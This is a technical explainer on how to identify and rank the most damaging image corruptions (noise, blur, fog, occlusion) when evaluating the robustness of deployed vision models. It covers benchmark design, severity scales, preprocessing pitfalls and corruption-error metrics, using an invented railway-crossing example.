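# Identifying the Dominant Distribution Shift in Safety Evaluations of Deployed Vision Systems

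## What a distribution shift is and what makes one dominant

A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgment about it, such as what kind of object it shows or whether a person is standing in the road. Developers train the model on one collection of images and measure its accuracy on another, for which they know the correct answers. Both collections tend to consist of clear images. In use, camera shake, fog and dirt on the lens degrade the images, and accuracy falls. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the loss of accuracy on naturally degraded images is often as much as 30 to 40 per cent.

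A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or test a model and the images it receives in use. Safety evaluators usually face several shifts at once, and they often try to identify the dominant one, which is the shift that does the most damage. Which shift is dominant depends not only on the model but also on which tests the evaluators run, how strong they make them, and what they count as damage.

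### Corruptions, attacks and changes in class frequency

*Distribution shift* has a formal definition. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes), defines it as any change in the joint probability distribution of the input X and its label Y. The joint distribution, P(X, Y), describes how often each combination of picture and correct answer turns up. It splits into factors in two ways:

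P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Each standard type of distribution shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on one hospital's scans that does worse on scans from another hospital's equipment. In prior probability shift, or label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the example of "local news", which covers different stories depending on where the newspaper is.

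A corruption is a change in image quality, such as blur, noise, lower contrast or occlusion (something covering part of the view), that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues class corruptions as a form of covariate shift. Whether a change counts as a corruption can depend on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, added synthetic cloud when testing models that classify whole images, but not when testing models that label regions within an image. In one of the datasets for the second task, the models had to find real cloud, so adding synthetic cloud would have changed the correct answer. Occlusion can also change the correct answer in road scenes. A lorry that hides half a cyclist corrupts the image, but if it hides her completely, "no cyclist visible" is arguably correct.

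Changes in class frequency should be treated separately from changes in image quality because they are corrected differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of a disease whose prevalence differs between training and use. If a model errs more often on infected patients than on healthy ones, its accuracy falls as the disease spreads, even if the scans are as sharp as before. When the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem can be used to correct the model's probabilities, as *Shift Happens* describes, but this correction can't restore detail lost to blur. The two changes are also easy to confuse in field data, because a comparison of clear summer footage with foggy winter footage may measure the effects of both more fog and fewer cyclists.

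An attacker tailors an alteration of the image to one model, and people often cannot see it. Corruptions such as fog have no target, so robustness to them is naturally measured as an average over the conditions that occur, rather than as the worst case used for attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives both definitions. For corruptions, it takes the probability that a classifier f still gives the right label, f(c(x)) = y, and averages it over the corruptions c. For attacks, it cites the usual formulation, which is the lowest accuracy that any alteration within a small size limit can produce.

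Researchers disagree on whether a corruption is a distribution shift. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list distribution shifts, noisy inputs and attacks as separate requirements. Drenkow and colleagues treat a corruption as a rare draw from a distribution that has not changed. In their view, a snow-covered street sign in Florida is improbable but comes from the same distribution as the sunny images, while moving a car to a country with different signs and another language is a true shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the kinds of noise, blur and compression that standard tests add are no longer shifts for a model trained on a large collection of web images. They searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with these corruptions.

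Whether a corruption counts as a distribution shift depends largely on what the corrupted image is compared with. Li and colleagues compare it with the training data, and Drenkow and colleagues with everything the world might produce. A safety evaluator has a third reference, the clean test images (those with no corruption applied) used to measure the system's stated accuracy. Foggy images differ from these even if the training data included fog, and in that sense a corruption is a distribution shift. Li and colleagues' point still limits what a good score can show, since a model may do well on blurred images because it was trained on some.

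### The corruption sweep

To find out how much each corruption hurts, evaluators usually run a corruption sweep: they test the model on every corruption at every chosen strength, one corruption at a time. The template is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released with their 2019 paper. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with known labels, and applies 15 corruptions by algorithm. They fall into four groups:

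- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Most of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Each corruption has five numbered severity levels, which makes 75 settings. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruptions within a level, so that each image gets its own fog cloud, for example.

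The evaluator takes a finished model that has not trained on these corruptions and measures its accuracy on the clean images, then on the same images under each of the 75 settings. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy minus the corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. Because the photographs and labels are the same both times, a change in the mix of classes cannot cause the drop, as it could with the summer and winter footage. The corruptions are not quite isolated, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. An image with Gaussian noise therefore also has a little JPEG damage.

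Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to compare classifiers on a fixed set of tests, so that researchers could not pick the corruptions that made their own model look good. They did not build it to compare corruptions, which limits its use for identifying a dominant shift. They warn that fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does, so their score divides a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of an older network, AlexNet. Nothing in the design makes level 3 fog and level 3 brightness equally strong. None of the 15 corruptions puts a solid object in front of the subject, so an evaluator who relies on ImageNet-C alone cannot find that occlusion is the worst condition.

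### Four meanings of "dominant"

The question "Which shift is dominant?" has at least four possible meanings, which a small example can distinguish. A railway mounts a camera at a level crossing, and a model warns the driver of an approaching train when something is standing on the track. Four conditions make the model less reliable: sensor noise at night, motion blur when wind shakes the mast, low contrast in fog, and occlusion when mud covers part of the camera's window. The example and all figures in the table are invented. Exposure is the share of operating time during which a condition is present.

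| Condition | Accuracy drop at equal strength (points) | Mean accuracy drop on the test grid (points) | Exposure | Extra errors per 10,000 images in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 18 | 9 | 3% | 27 |
| Motion blur | 10 | 22 | 2% | 44 |
| Low contrast | 8 | 7 | 20% | 140 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 12 | 1% | 12 |

One evaluator wants to know which of the four corruptions does the most damage at equal strength. She adjusts them until a panel of viewers finds the images equally degraded, then measures how much the model's performance drops. Noise causes the largest drop, at 18 points. This result describes a weakness of the model, but it holds only for her measure of strength. The order might have been different if she had equalised the change in pixel values instead.

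A colleague runs a ready-made test grid, with five preset severities per corruption, and averages the results. Motion blur causes the largest drop, at 22 points, because the grid's blur levels run to extremes while its noise levels are mild. Most published rankings also use preset severities. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions about videos, with twelve corruptions at one fixed strength each. Glass occlusion, which imitates a partly obscured pane, caused the largest drop in every model, at 20.1 points on average, followed by defocus blur at 14.1. However, the benchmark applied glass occlusion only to scenes of daily life. Its driving videos had rain, snow, night and fog, and of these, snow caused the largest drop, at 9.5 points. He and colleagues caution that the different corruptions were applied to different videos at preset strengths, so the order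 describes their test and is not a general ranking of difficulty.

Which shift is dominant can depend on the kind of failure the evaluator is worried about, even within one experiment. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied seven corruptions to 2,000 road images and recorded flips, meaning changes in the model's verdict of "hazardous" or "not hazardous", whether or not the first verdict was right. Motion blur caused the most flips overall, 24.2 per cent, mainly by making the model miss scenes it had called hazardous. Occlusion caused the most flips from "not hazardous" to "hazardous", 15.3 per cent of verdicts against 4.2 per cent under motion blur. Motion blur would therefore be dominant for an evaluator worried about missed hazards, and occlusion for one worried about needless braking.

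The railway's safety manager wants to know which condition contributes most to expected harm in operation, so she also needs to know exposure, or how often each condition occurs. Out of 10,000 images, 2,000 have fog, and a 7-point drop on those makes 140 extra errors. Motion blur causes a drop about three times as large but affects only 200 images, which makes 44 extra errors. Low contrast from fog is therefore dominant by a wide margin, despite having the smallest drop on the grid. This calculation assumes that the conditions never coincide, that real fog reduces performance as much as the grid's fog, and that all errors are equally harmful. The last assumption is false at a level crossing, where a false alarm stops a train but a missed van can kill people.

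A sensitivity ranking orders conditions by how much damage each does when present. A risk ranking also counts how often the system meets each condition and how serious the resulting errors are. ImageNet-C produces only a sensitivity ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich include the real-world frequency of each corruption in their formal set-up, but their summary score gives all 15 types equal weight.

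The dominant shift can also mean the one that caused a particular failure. For example, on a still, clear morning, the system misses a van on the crossing while mud covers the lower left of the window. Engineers clean the window and park the same van in the same place in the same light, and the model detects it every time. Occlusion caused this failure, even though it ranks last both at equal strength and in expected harm. Those rankings are averages over many images, so they don't identify the cause of a single failure.

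Noise, motion blur, low contrast and occlusion are each the dominant shift at this crossing by some measure, so the term "dominant" is usable only when the measure is stated.

### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

The people who ask fall roughly into developers, assessors and regulators, and they tend to need different measures.

Developers ask which shift is dominant while they can still change the system. If noise hurts the crossing model more than other shifts of equal strength do, they can collect night-time images and train on them, or fit a camera with a better sensor. A sensitivity ranking suits this work because it shows which shifts the model handles badly.

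An assessor, either an outside body or a safety team within the company, needs a ranking of the risks to decide whether the system may go into service and under what limits. If low contrast ranks highest, the assessor might restrict the operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend the system to work, so that in fog trains slow down and drivers don't rely on the warning. The railway could instead add a sensor that does not depend on visible light, such as radar.

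Regulators may also set conditions in advance, but much of their work starts from an accident, as with the US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility. They therefore need to know what caused particular failures. For the missed van, they could sensibly require a separate monitor that detects a dirty window, raises an alarm and takes the camera out of use until somebody has cleaned it.

Acting on the wrong measure costs money and leaves most of the danger in place. Suppose the railway is told that noise is "the dominant shift", but not by which measure, and buys low-light cameras for every crossing. The four conditions together cause 223 extra errors per 10,000 images. The new cameras can remove at most 27 of these, and the 140 caused by fog will remain.

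## Choosing the corruptions and setting their strength

A corruption sweep ranks only the corruptions the evaluator includes. The railway in the example tested noise, motion blur, low contrast and occlusion. If its camera faces west and the evening sun shines straight into the lens, glare may do more damage than any of these four. The sweep would still rank one of the four first, and nothing in its results would show that an important corruption was missing.

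### Drawing up the candidate list

Some candidate corruptions come from the operating domain and occur in front of the lens, such as fog, low sun, rain or a passing lorry. The rest come from the camera: a lens that drifts out of focus in hot weather, a noisy sensor, a dirty window, and a data link that compresses the video or drops parts of it. A practical way to find them all is to follow the light from its source to the model and ask at each stage what could go wrong.

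Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, chose corruptions using a checklist called CV-HAZOP. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, is a method from the chemical industry in which engineers take each property of a process and ask what happens if there is more of it, less of it or none. CV-HAZOP applies this method to computer vision, dividing the process into light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries. They dropped those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because altering a single image cannot represent them.

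They then looked for software that could imitate the remaining hazards. Two libraries offered 50 image transformations, of which 45 matched a hazard and 31 could vary smoothly in strength. Keeping one transformation per checklist entry left eight: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. This list omits motion blur, fog and solid occlusion. The cuts were reasonable for a study that had to pay people to look at the images, but no corruption was dropped because it was harmless. An evaluator who shortens her list like this should record what she dropped, since the dominant shift may be among the dropped corruptions.

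Hazards that unfold over time matter a good deal for video. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests 33 models that combine the views from a car's cameras into a map of the road seen from above. Its eight corruptions, each at three strengths, include two equipment failures: cameras that stop sending images, and frames that go missing at random. Lost frames left DETR3D, the baseline model, with 62 per cent of its clean detection score. Only snow did more damage, leaving it with 45 per cent. A list copied from ImageNet-C would have missed lost frames, because ImageNet-C consists of still photographs.

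How finely the evaluator divides the list also affects the result. If she enters Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise separately but occlusion only once, noise has three chances of coming first. Merging the three removes that advantage but hides differences that can affect a neural network even when people hardly notice them. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that human accuracy fell in the same way under four kinds of noise, while the neural networks they tested were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise under heavy corruption. A sensible compromise is to list "sensor noise" as one candidate and generate it with the kind of noise that the actual sensor produces.

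### Why equal levels are not equal strengths

A severity level stands for a parameter value that the benchmark's designers picked for one corruption, such as a blur radius in pixels or a JPEG quality setting. They make sure level 4 looks worse than level 3 of the same corruption, but a blur radius and a quality setting have no common unit.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a large recent benchmark, shows how misleading the labels can be. It tests 11 vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words, from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma). It uses 49 corruptions. 42 of them come at a low, a medium and a high level, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings (42 × 3 + 7). Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily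 on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks for professional-level reasoning in subjects from art to pharmacy. The main results are averages over nine of the models and leave out two versions of Qwen that reason at length before answering.

On MMBench, low-level glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Cutting the brightness to a tenth, the high level, lowered it by 1.6 points. High-level JPEG compression lowered it by less than one point for the Qwen and InternVL models. The brightness results are not quite consistent. The paper reports an average drop of 4.0 points for the three standard Qwen models, but only about 3.1 per cent of their answers went from right to wrong, and the drop cannot exceed that share. Both figures are smaller than the 8.1-point drop from glass blur.

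Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a corruption looks only weakly predicts how hard it is for a model. They suggest that these models, which cut an image into small patches, tolerate changes of tone but not changes that disturb the structure inside a patch. That may be right, but the comparison between glass blur and darkness is weak evidence for it, because nobody had measured "low" glass blur and "high" darkness on a common scale. The result may only show that the two severity schedules don't match. For example, Xie and colleagues give a scale factor of 0.3 for their hardest level of darkness, while a brightness factor of 0.3 is the medium level in VLM-RobustBench.

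Reversals within a single corruption are better evidence because its levels have an agreed order. In the InternVL models, glass blur lowered scores by 9.8 points at the low level, 8.3 at the medium and 7.1 at the high. Across all models and corruptions, at least one stronger level did less damage than a weaker one in 30 per cent of cases on MMBench and 56 per cent on MMMU-Pro. For glass blur, the reversal may come from how the effect is generated. It usually combines scrambling neighbouring pixels with smoothing them, but the published schedule increases only the width of the smoothing. If the scrambling stays the same, more smoothing could partly hide it and make the "high" level easier.

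The most damaging corruption therefore depends on the level. On MMBench, glass blur did the most damage in eight of the nine models at the low level. At the high level, upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, did the most damage in all nine.

It also depends on the questions. Some questions can be answered without looking, so Saxena and colleagues also removed the images altogether and measured how much accuracy fell. The loss was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which leaves much less for any corruption to destroy. To compare the two sets, they divide each accuracy drop by this loss. The result is the share of the image's contribution that the corruption removes:

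| Corruption at the high level | Share lost on MMBench | Share lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 53.8% | 73.3% |
| Zoom blur | 24.7% | 77.6% |

The order on MMMU-Pro is the reverse of that on MMBench. On MMBench, upsampling caused the largest drop in each of the 11 models, between 26 and 34 points. On MMMU-Pro, the largest drop came from upsampling in five models, elastic distortion in three Qwen models, and zoom blur in the three InternVL models. Some of these results are ties, and others may be due to chance in a sample of 532 questions.

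A railway could not use this ranking as it stands, because the list of corruptions behind it is too long as well as too general. Turning the image upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their high level, but a camera bolted to a mast does not turn upside down. Mirroring an image can even change the correct answer, if the question is which of two objects is on the left. Evaluators should remove corruptions that cannot occur in deployment before running the test, or one of them may rank first.

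### Physical units

The most concrete way to set the strength of a corruption is to work from its cause. If wind swings the crossing camera so that the image moves at 400 pixels per second, and the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, every point smears over 8 pixels. For fog, the evaluator can start from the visibility V, which meteorologists define as the distance over which 95 per cent of the light is lost. The contrast of an object at distance d then falls exponentially:

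remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

When visibility is 200 metres, a van 100 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. The natural unit for mud is the share of the window it covers.

The railway's engineers can interpret these settings and check them against weather records and the camera's data sheet. However, the settings do not make the tests equal in strength, because there is no physical scale for comparing an 8-pixel smear with fog that limits visibility to 200 metres.

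Physical units also don't determine which strength should count. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 satellite-imagery models on physically motivated shifts at graded severities. It found that the ranking of the models changed as severity rose, and that by grade 3 their ranking on clean images was a poor guide to their ranking on degraded ones. The study didn't rank corruptions, but their order could change with severity in the same way.

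### Distance in pixels

The evaluator can put all the corruptions on one scale by measuring how much they change pixel values. She picks a measure such as mean squared error, the average squared difference between each pixel's value before and after corruption. Then she increases each corruption's strength until its average error over the test images reaches the same target. This method is quick, requires no volunteers, and works for any corruption that keeps the image the same size.

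The measure does not account for what the changed pixels showed. Slightly brightening an image changes every pixel but hides nothing, while a blur that hides a distant cyclist may change only the few pixels around her. Hu and colleagues reject mean squared error because it does not adequately reflect the change people see.

In their bird's-eye-view driving study, Xie and colleagues used a cruder statistic, the histogram, which counts how many pixels have each value. Motion blur barely changed the histogram but left DETR3D with only 63 per cent of its clean score. The model kept 95 per cent when the images were brightened, even though that shifts the whole histogram. A histogram doesn't record where the dark and light pixels are. Motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so it can blur the edges of cars and pedestrians while leaving the overall counts much the same.

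If an evaluator matched the strength of corruptions by how much they change an image's histogram, she would have to blur an image severely to match a modest brightening. Motion blur would then rank as the dominant shift by a wide margin, mainly because of her choice of scale.

### Distance as people perceive it

Perceptual measures try to count only the changes that matter to a viewer. The one that Hu and colleagues chose is Visual Information Fidelity, or VIF, which estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives. A perfect copy scores 1. They define the visual change between an image x and its corrupted version x′ as

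Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. The measure applies to each image separately, which matters because the same parameter can have opposite effects. Brightening an already bright photograph makes objects harder to see, but brightening a dark one makes them easier to see.

Shen and colleagues turned this into a test procedure. They draw parameter values at random from a corruption's whole range, apply them to images, and compute Δv for each result. They then group the images by Δv, measure the model's accuracy in each group, and fit a smooth curve a(v) through the points. The model's score for that corruption is the area under the curve, which is its average accuracy over all degrees of visual change:

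R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

Evaluators can then compare two corruptions at any value of Δv or over the whole range. The scores no longer depend on where someone set the five severity levels.

Shen and colleagues also used Δv to check ImageNet-C. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 steps and counted how many each corruption's five levels covered. Brightness covered 59 per cent of the scale, Gaussian noise 44 per cent, and motion blur and glass blur 33 per cent each. ImageNet-C also has almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5, whereas its Gaussian blur images cluster around the middle of the scale. Averaging over the five levels therefore compares mostly heavy noise with mostly moderate blur. If noise appears to do the most harm, the placement of the levels may be part of the reason.

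VIF suits corruptions that weaken the image signal locally or add noise to it, such as blur, fading and grain. It does not suit geometric changes, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot measure the strength of a camera tilt. It is also a poor fit for a patch of mud that hides part of the picture and leaves most of it untouched. This would leave occlusion off the common scale for the level crossing. Weighting all values of Δv equally is a further choice, since Δv may stay below 0.4 for as long as a camera is in use.

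### The point where people begin to fail

Another approach is to measure how strong a corruption can become before people start making mistakes. Hu and colleagues use this limit as a safety requirement, so a change in the image that does not affect people's performance should not affect the model's either.

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. They used 1,000 altered images for each of the eight transformations, and five people judged each image. They then sorted the images by visual change and found the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. On photographs from ImageNet, this limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour jitter. They tested 13 models within the limits, and none met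 the requirements with 95 per cent confidence.

An evaluator can match the strengths of different corruptions by setting each one to its own limit and comparing the accuracy drops. People can still do the task at these strengths, so a large drop reflects a weakness in the model rather than a lack of information in the image.

The limits also show that corruptions with equal visual change can differ in difficulty, even for people. At a visual change of 0.6, people already do worse on images with colour jitter but have no trouble with defocused ones. Two evaluators who both say they matched corruptions "perceptually" may therefore have run quite different tests, one at equal Δv and the other at the human limits.

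The limits take a lot of work to measure and do not transfer well between datasets. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of very low-resolution images, the limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and the limit for frost from 0.84 to 0.61. The limit also depends on how failure is defined. For contrast on ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.77, but at 0.28 they began to give different answers from those they gave for the originals. The railway would need its own volunteers to look at its footage and judge whether something is on the track.

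Shen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Hu's, extended the work to 14 corruptions, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. No network matched human accuracy across the full range of visual change. The gap was widest for blur, which by this measure is the dominant weakness of the networks tested. But under very heavy Gaussian noise, with a visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than the participants. A requirement that stops at the human limit would exclude such conditions, even if the system has to work in them.

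### The range measured in the field

The evaluator can also base the strengths on footage from the site where the system will work. The railway records some months of footage and estimates the smear length, noise, contrast and covered area in each frame. For each condition, it sets the moderate level at the median and the severe level at the 95th percentile of the frames where that condition is present. Severe fog is then thicker than the fog in 95% of the foggy frames from this crossing.

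Levels set this way serve a different purpose from the human limits. If the mast is stiff, even its worst shaking may smear the image by only 2 pixels, and motion blur will do little damage in the test however badly the model handles blur in general. That result is useful to an assessor of this crossing, but it could mislead a developer, who may sell the same model to a railway with flimsier masts. Hu and colleagues drew parameter values evenly from the whole range in their own tests, but they note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics than elsewhere.

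Field measurements have practical problems too. The railway has no clean copy of a foggy frame, so it must estimate the fog's strength from the frame itself. Software that detects faint edges may misclassify fog as poor focus. A few months of footage may also miss the worst weather of the decade. For rare extremes, the evaluator has to return to physical units and calculate how a storm would affect the image.

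The human limits are probably the best of these scales for a developer, if measuring them is practical, but the field range is better for an assessor. Whichever scale the evaluator uses, she should publish the parameter values alongside the level numbers, because other people can't tell from "level 3" alone what she did to the images.

### How preparing the images changes the test

Even with carefully chosen settings, file storage can make the image that reaches the model different from the one the evaluator intended. Because Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as JPEGs, its JPEG test compresses images twice. The storage compression also probably alters noisy images more than blurred ones, because JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. Noise consists largely of fine detail, while a blurred image has little left to discard.

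An evaluator can avoid this by corrupting images in memory as the test runs, or by storing them in a lossless format such as PNG. If the real camera compresses its video, the test should include compression, but the clean images should be compressed the same way. Otherwise the accuracy drop for every corruption also includes the drop caused by compression.

Resizing can do more harm to a ranking. Most models take images of a fixed size, so their software shrinks the camera's images to fit. Suppose the crossing camera's images are eight times as wide and as high as the model's input, and the software shrinks them by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Independent noise then falls to an eighth of its strength, and a 16-pixel smear becomes a 2-pixel one. Shrinking doesn't change the share of contrast that fog removes or the share of the picture that mud covers. An evaluator who adds corruptions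 before resizing will therefore find noise and blur much milder than one who adds them afterwards at the same settings. Even with the same model, the first evaluator may conclude that low contrast is the dominant shift, while the second may conclude that it is noise.

The same issue arises in published benchmarks. Xie and colleagues corrupted images of 1600 × 900 pixels, but some of their models take inputs of only 704 × 256. Scaling the width from 1600 to 704 pixels reduces a blur radius of 15 pixels to less than 7. Some of the difference between two models' motion blur results may therefore come from their input sizes.

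Normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter the network, can also change the strength of a corruption. A common version subtracts the average value of the training images and divides by their standard deviation, which is roughly 0.225 for ordinary photographs on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 after this step, its standard deviation on the original scale is only about 0.02, less than a quarter of what she intended.

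Some systems instead normalise each image by its own average and standard deviation. This almost completely reverses a uniform loss of brightness or contrast by stretching the faded image back to the standard range. The remaining damage comes from rounding, which leaves only about 26 of the 256 possible values per colour when brightness falls to a tenth. A sweep that bypassed this normalisation could rank low contrast first, although it would barely affect the deployed system.

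It is safest to apply corruptions in the order in which they occur in reality. Fog comes first, because it lies between the object and the camera. Mud on the window follows, then blur from the lens or from movement, then sensor noise, and finally compression. The evaluator should apply each corruption at the camera's full resolution and pass the result through the deployed system's unmodified software, including its resizing and normalisation.

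## Measuring the damage and ranking the corruptions

Once the evaluator has fixed the corruptions and their strengths, running the sweep is routine. To rank the corruptions, she then has to choose a measure of damage, and different measures can put different corruptions first even when the model, images and outputs are the same.

### Running the sweep

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the measure of damage and write it down before seeing any results.
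2. Run the model on every clean image and save each output.
3. Do the same with the corrupted copies for every corruption setting.
4. For each setting, compute the damage by comparing the saved outputs with the correct labels or with the outputs on clean images.
5. Combine the severities of each corruption into one number, usually by averaging, and sort the corruptions by it.

If the railway tested four corruptions at five severities on, say, 2,000 images, it would run its model 42,000 times, including once on each clean image. ImageNet-C requires far more runs because it applies 75 combinations of corruption and severity to 50,000 photographs.

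Every output is worth saving, not just the accuracy for each setting. Two corruptions may both lower accuracy by 10 points, one by making the model miss vans on the track and the other by making it detect vans that aren't there. An evaluator who saved only the accuracies would have to rerun the sweep to tell the two apart.

### The error formulas

Let E(c, s) be the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, in per cent, and let E₀ be its error rate on clean images. With five severities, the average accuracy drop is

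accuracy drop(c) = (1/5) Σₛ E(c, s) − E₀

E₀ is the same for every corruption, so subtracting it from a model's error rates doesn't change how the corruptions rank. Dividing the resulting accuracy drops by the model's clean accuracy doesn't change the ranking either.

The score that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet-C can change it, because it divides by a different number for each corruption. Let B(c, s) and B₀ be the error rates of AlexNet, their baseline network. The Corruption Error, or CE, is

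CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ B(c, s)

A CE of 80 for Gaussian noise means that the classifier makes 80 errors for every 100 that AlexNet makes on the same noisy images. The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE = (1/15) Σ꜀ CE(c)

A classifier can have a good mCE simply because it is accurate to begin with, even if corruption hurts it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a score that compares the increases in error:

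Relative CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ [E(c, s) − E₀] / Σₛ [B(c, s) − B₀]

The division by AlexNet's errors was meant for comparing classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the division makes errors comparable across corruption types, which allows the 15 values to be averaged into one score per classifier. This comparability does not justify ranking the corruptions by CE, because the corruption with the highest CE is the one on which the classifier has improved least over AlexNet, which may not be the one that causes the most errors.

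According to the 2019 paper, any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, in which case CE is the plain error rate. Changing the baseline probably matters little when comparing classifiers, since the same divisors apply to all of them, but it can change which corruption ranks first.

### Three winners for one network

The 2019 results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, show this. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so readers can undo the division by multiplying that error by ResNet-50's CE. This gives ResNet-50's own error rate, and subtracting its clean error of 23.9 per cent gives the accuracy drop. The table shows six of the 15 corruptions.

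| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy drop (points) | ResNet-50 Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 52.7 | 107 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 126 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 49.4 | 107 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 31.0 | 146 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 22.8 | 132 |
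| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 62 |

Glass blur has the highest CE, at 89, but impulse noise causes the most errors. The published CE values are whole numbers, so the error rates calculated from them are approximate. Even allowing for rounding, the error rate is at least 76.1 per cent for impulse noise and at most 74.0 per cent for glass blur. Glass blur and shot noise are too close to tell which ranks second.

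Elastic distortion ranks first by relative CE, although at least ten other corruptions cause more errors. AlexNet lost only 21.1 points of accuracy to elastic distortion, while ResNet-50 lost 31.0. ResNet-50 started with higher accuracy and was still the more accurate of the two on the distorted images.

Relative CE is unsuitable for finding the most damaging corruption. Suppose a corruption destroys the image, so that both networks get every answer wrong. ResNet-50 would lose all 76.1 points of its accuracy and AlexNet all 56.5, for a Relative CE of 135. Elastic distortion, which leaves ResNet-50 with 45 per cent accuracy, would still rank as more damaging, with a Relative CE of 146.

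A separately trained ResNet-50 supports the result for impulse noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020), a study of a training method, reports error rates without dividing them by AlexNet's. Its ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 76.8 per cent under impulse noise and 74.5 per cent under glass blur. The results differ more on snow, which also caused an error rate of 74.5 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent in the 2019 results. Fischer and Alemi note that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C images, which may explain part of the gap.

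Fischer and Alemi also trained a ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, which automatically alters the training images to add variety. Its error under impulse noise was 66.4 per cent, lower than under glass blur (67.1) or snow (68.3). So even by the plain error rate, the dominant shift can change when developers train the same network differently.

CE can still be useful if a developer replaces AlexNet with the previous version of her model. A CE above 100 for a given corruption then means the new version makes more errors under that corruption than the old one. The corruption with the highest CE is not necessarily the most damaging, though.

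### Counting flips

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which are expensive to collect in the field. Counting flips requires no labels, but the count includes wrong predictions that become correct. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and a corruption makes it wrong on 12 of those but right on 4 of the others. Accuracy drops by 8 points, but at least 16 predictions flip.

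Hendrycks and Dietterich used flips in ImageNet-P, a companion test of short image sequences in which a corruption or movement develops in small steps. For most sequences, the flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames on which the classifier gives different answers. They again divide by AlexNet's result, which again changes which type ranks worst. Relative to AlexNet, ResNet-50 does worst on zoom blur, with 72 flips for every 100 of AlexNet's. Without the division, zoom blur ranks only eighth of the ten types, with a flip probability of 4.3 per cent, and shot noise ranks first, with 17.4 per cent.

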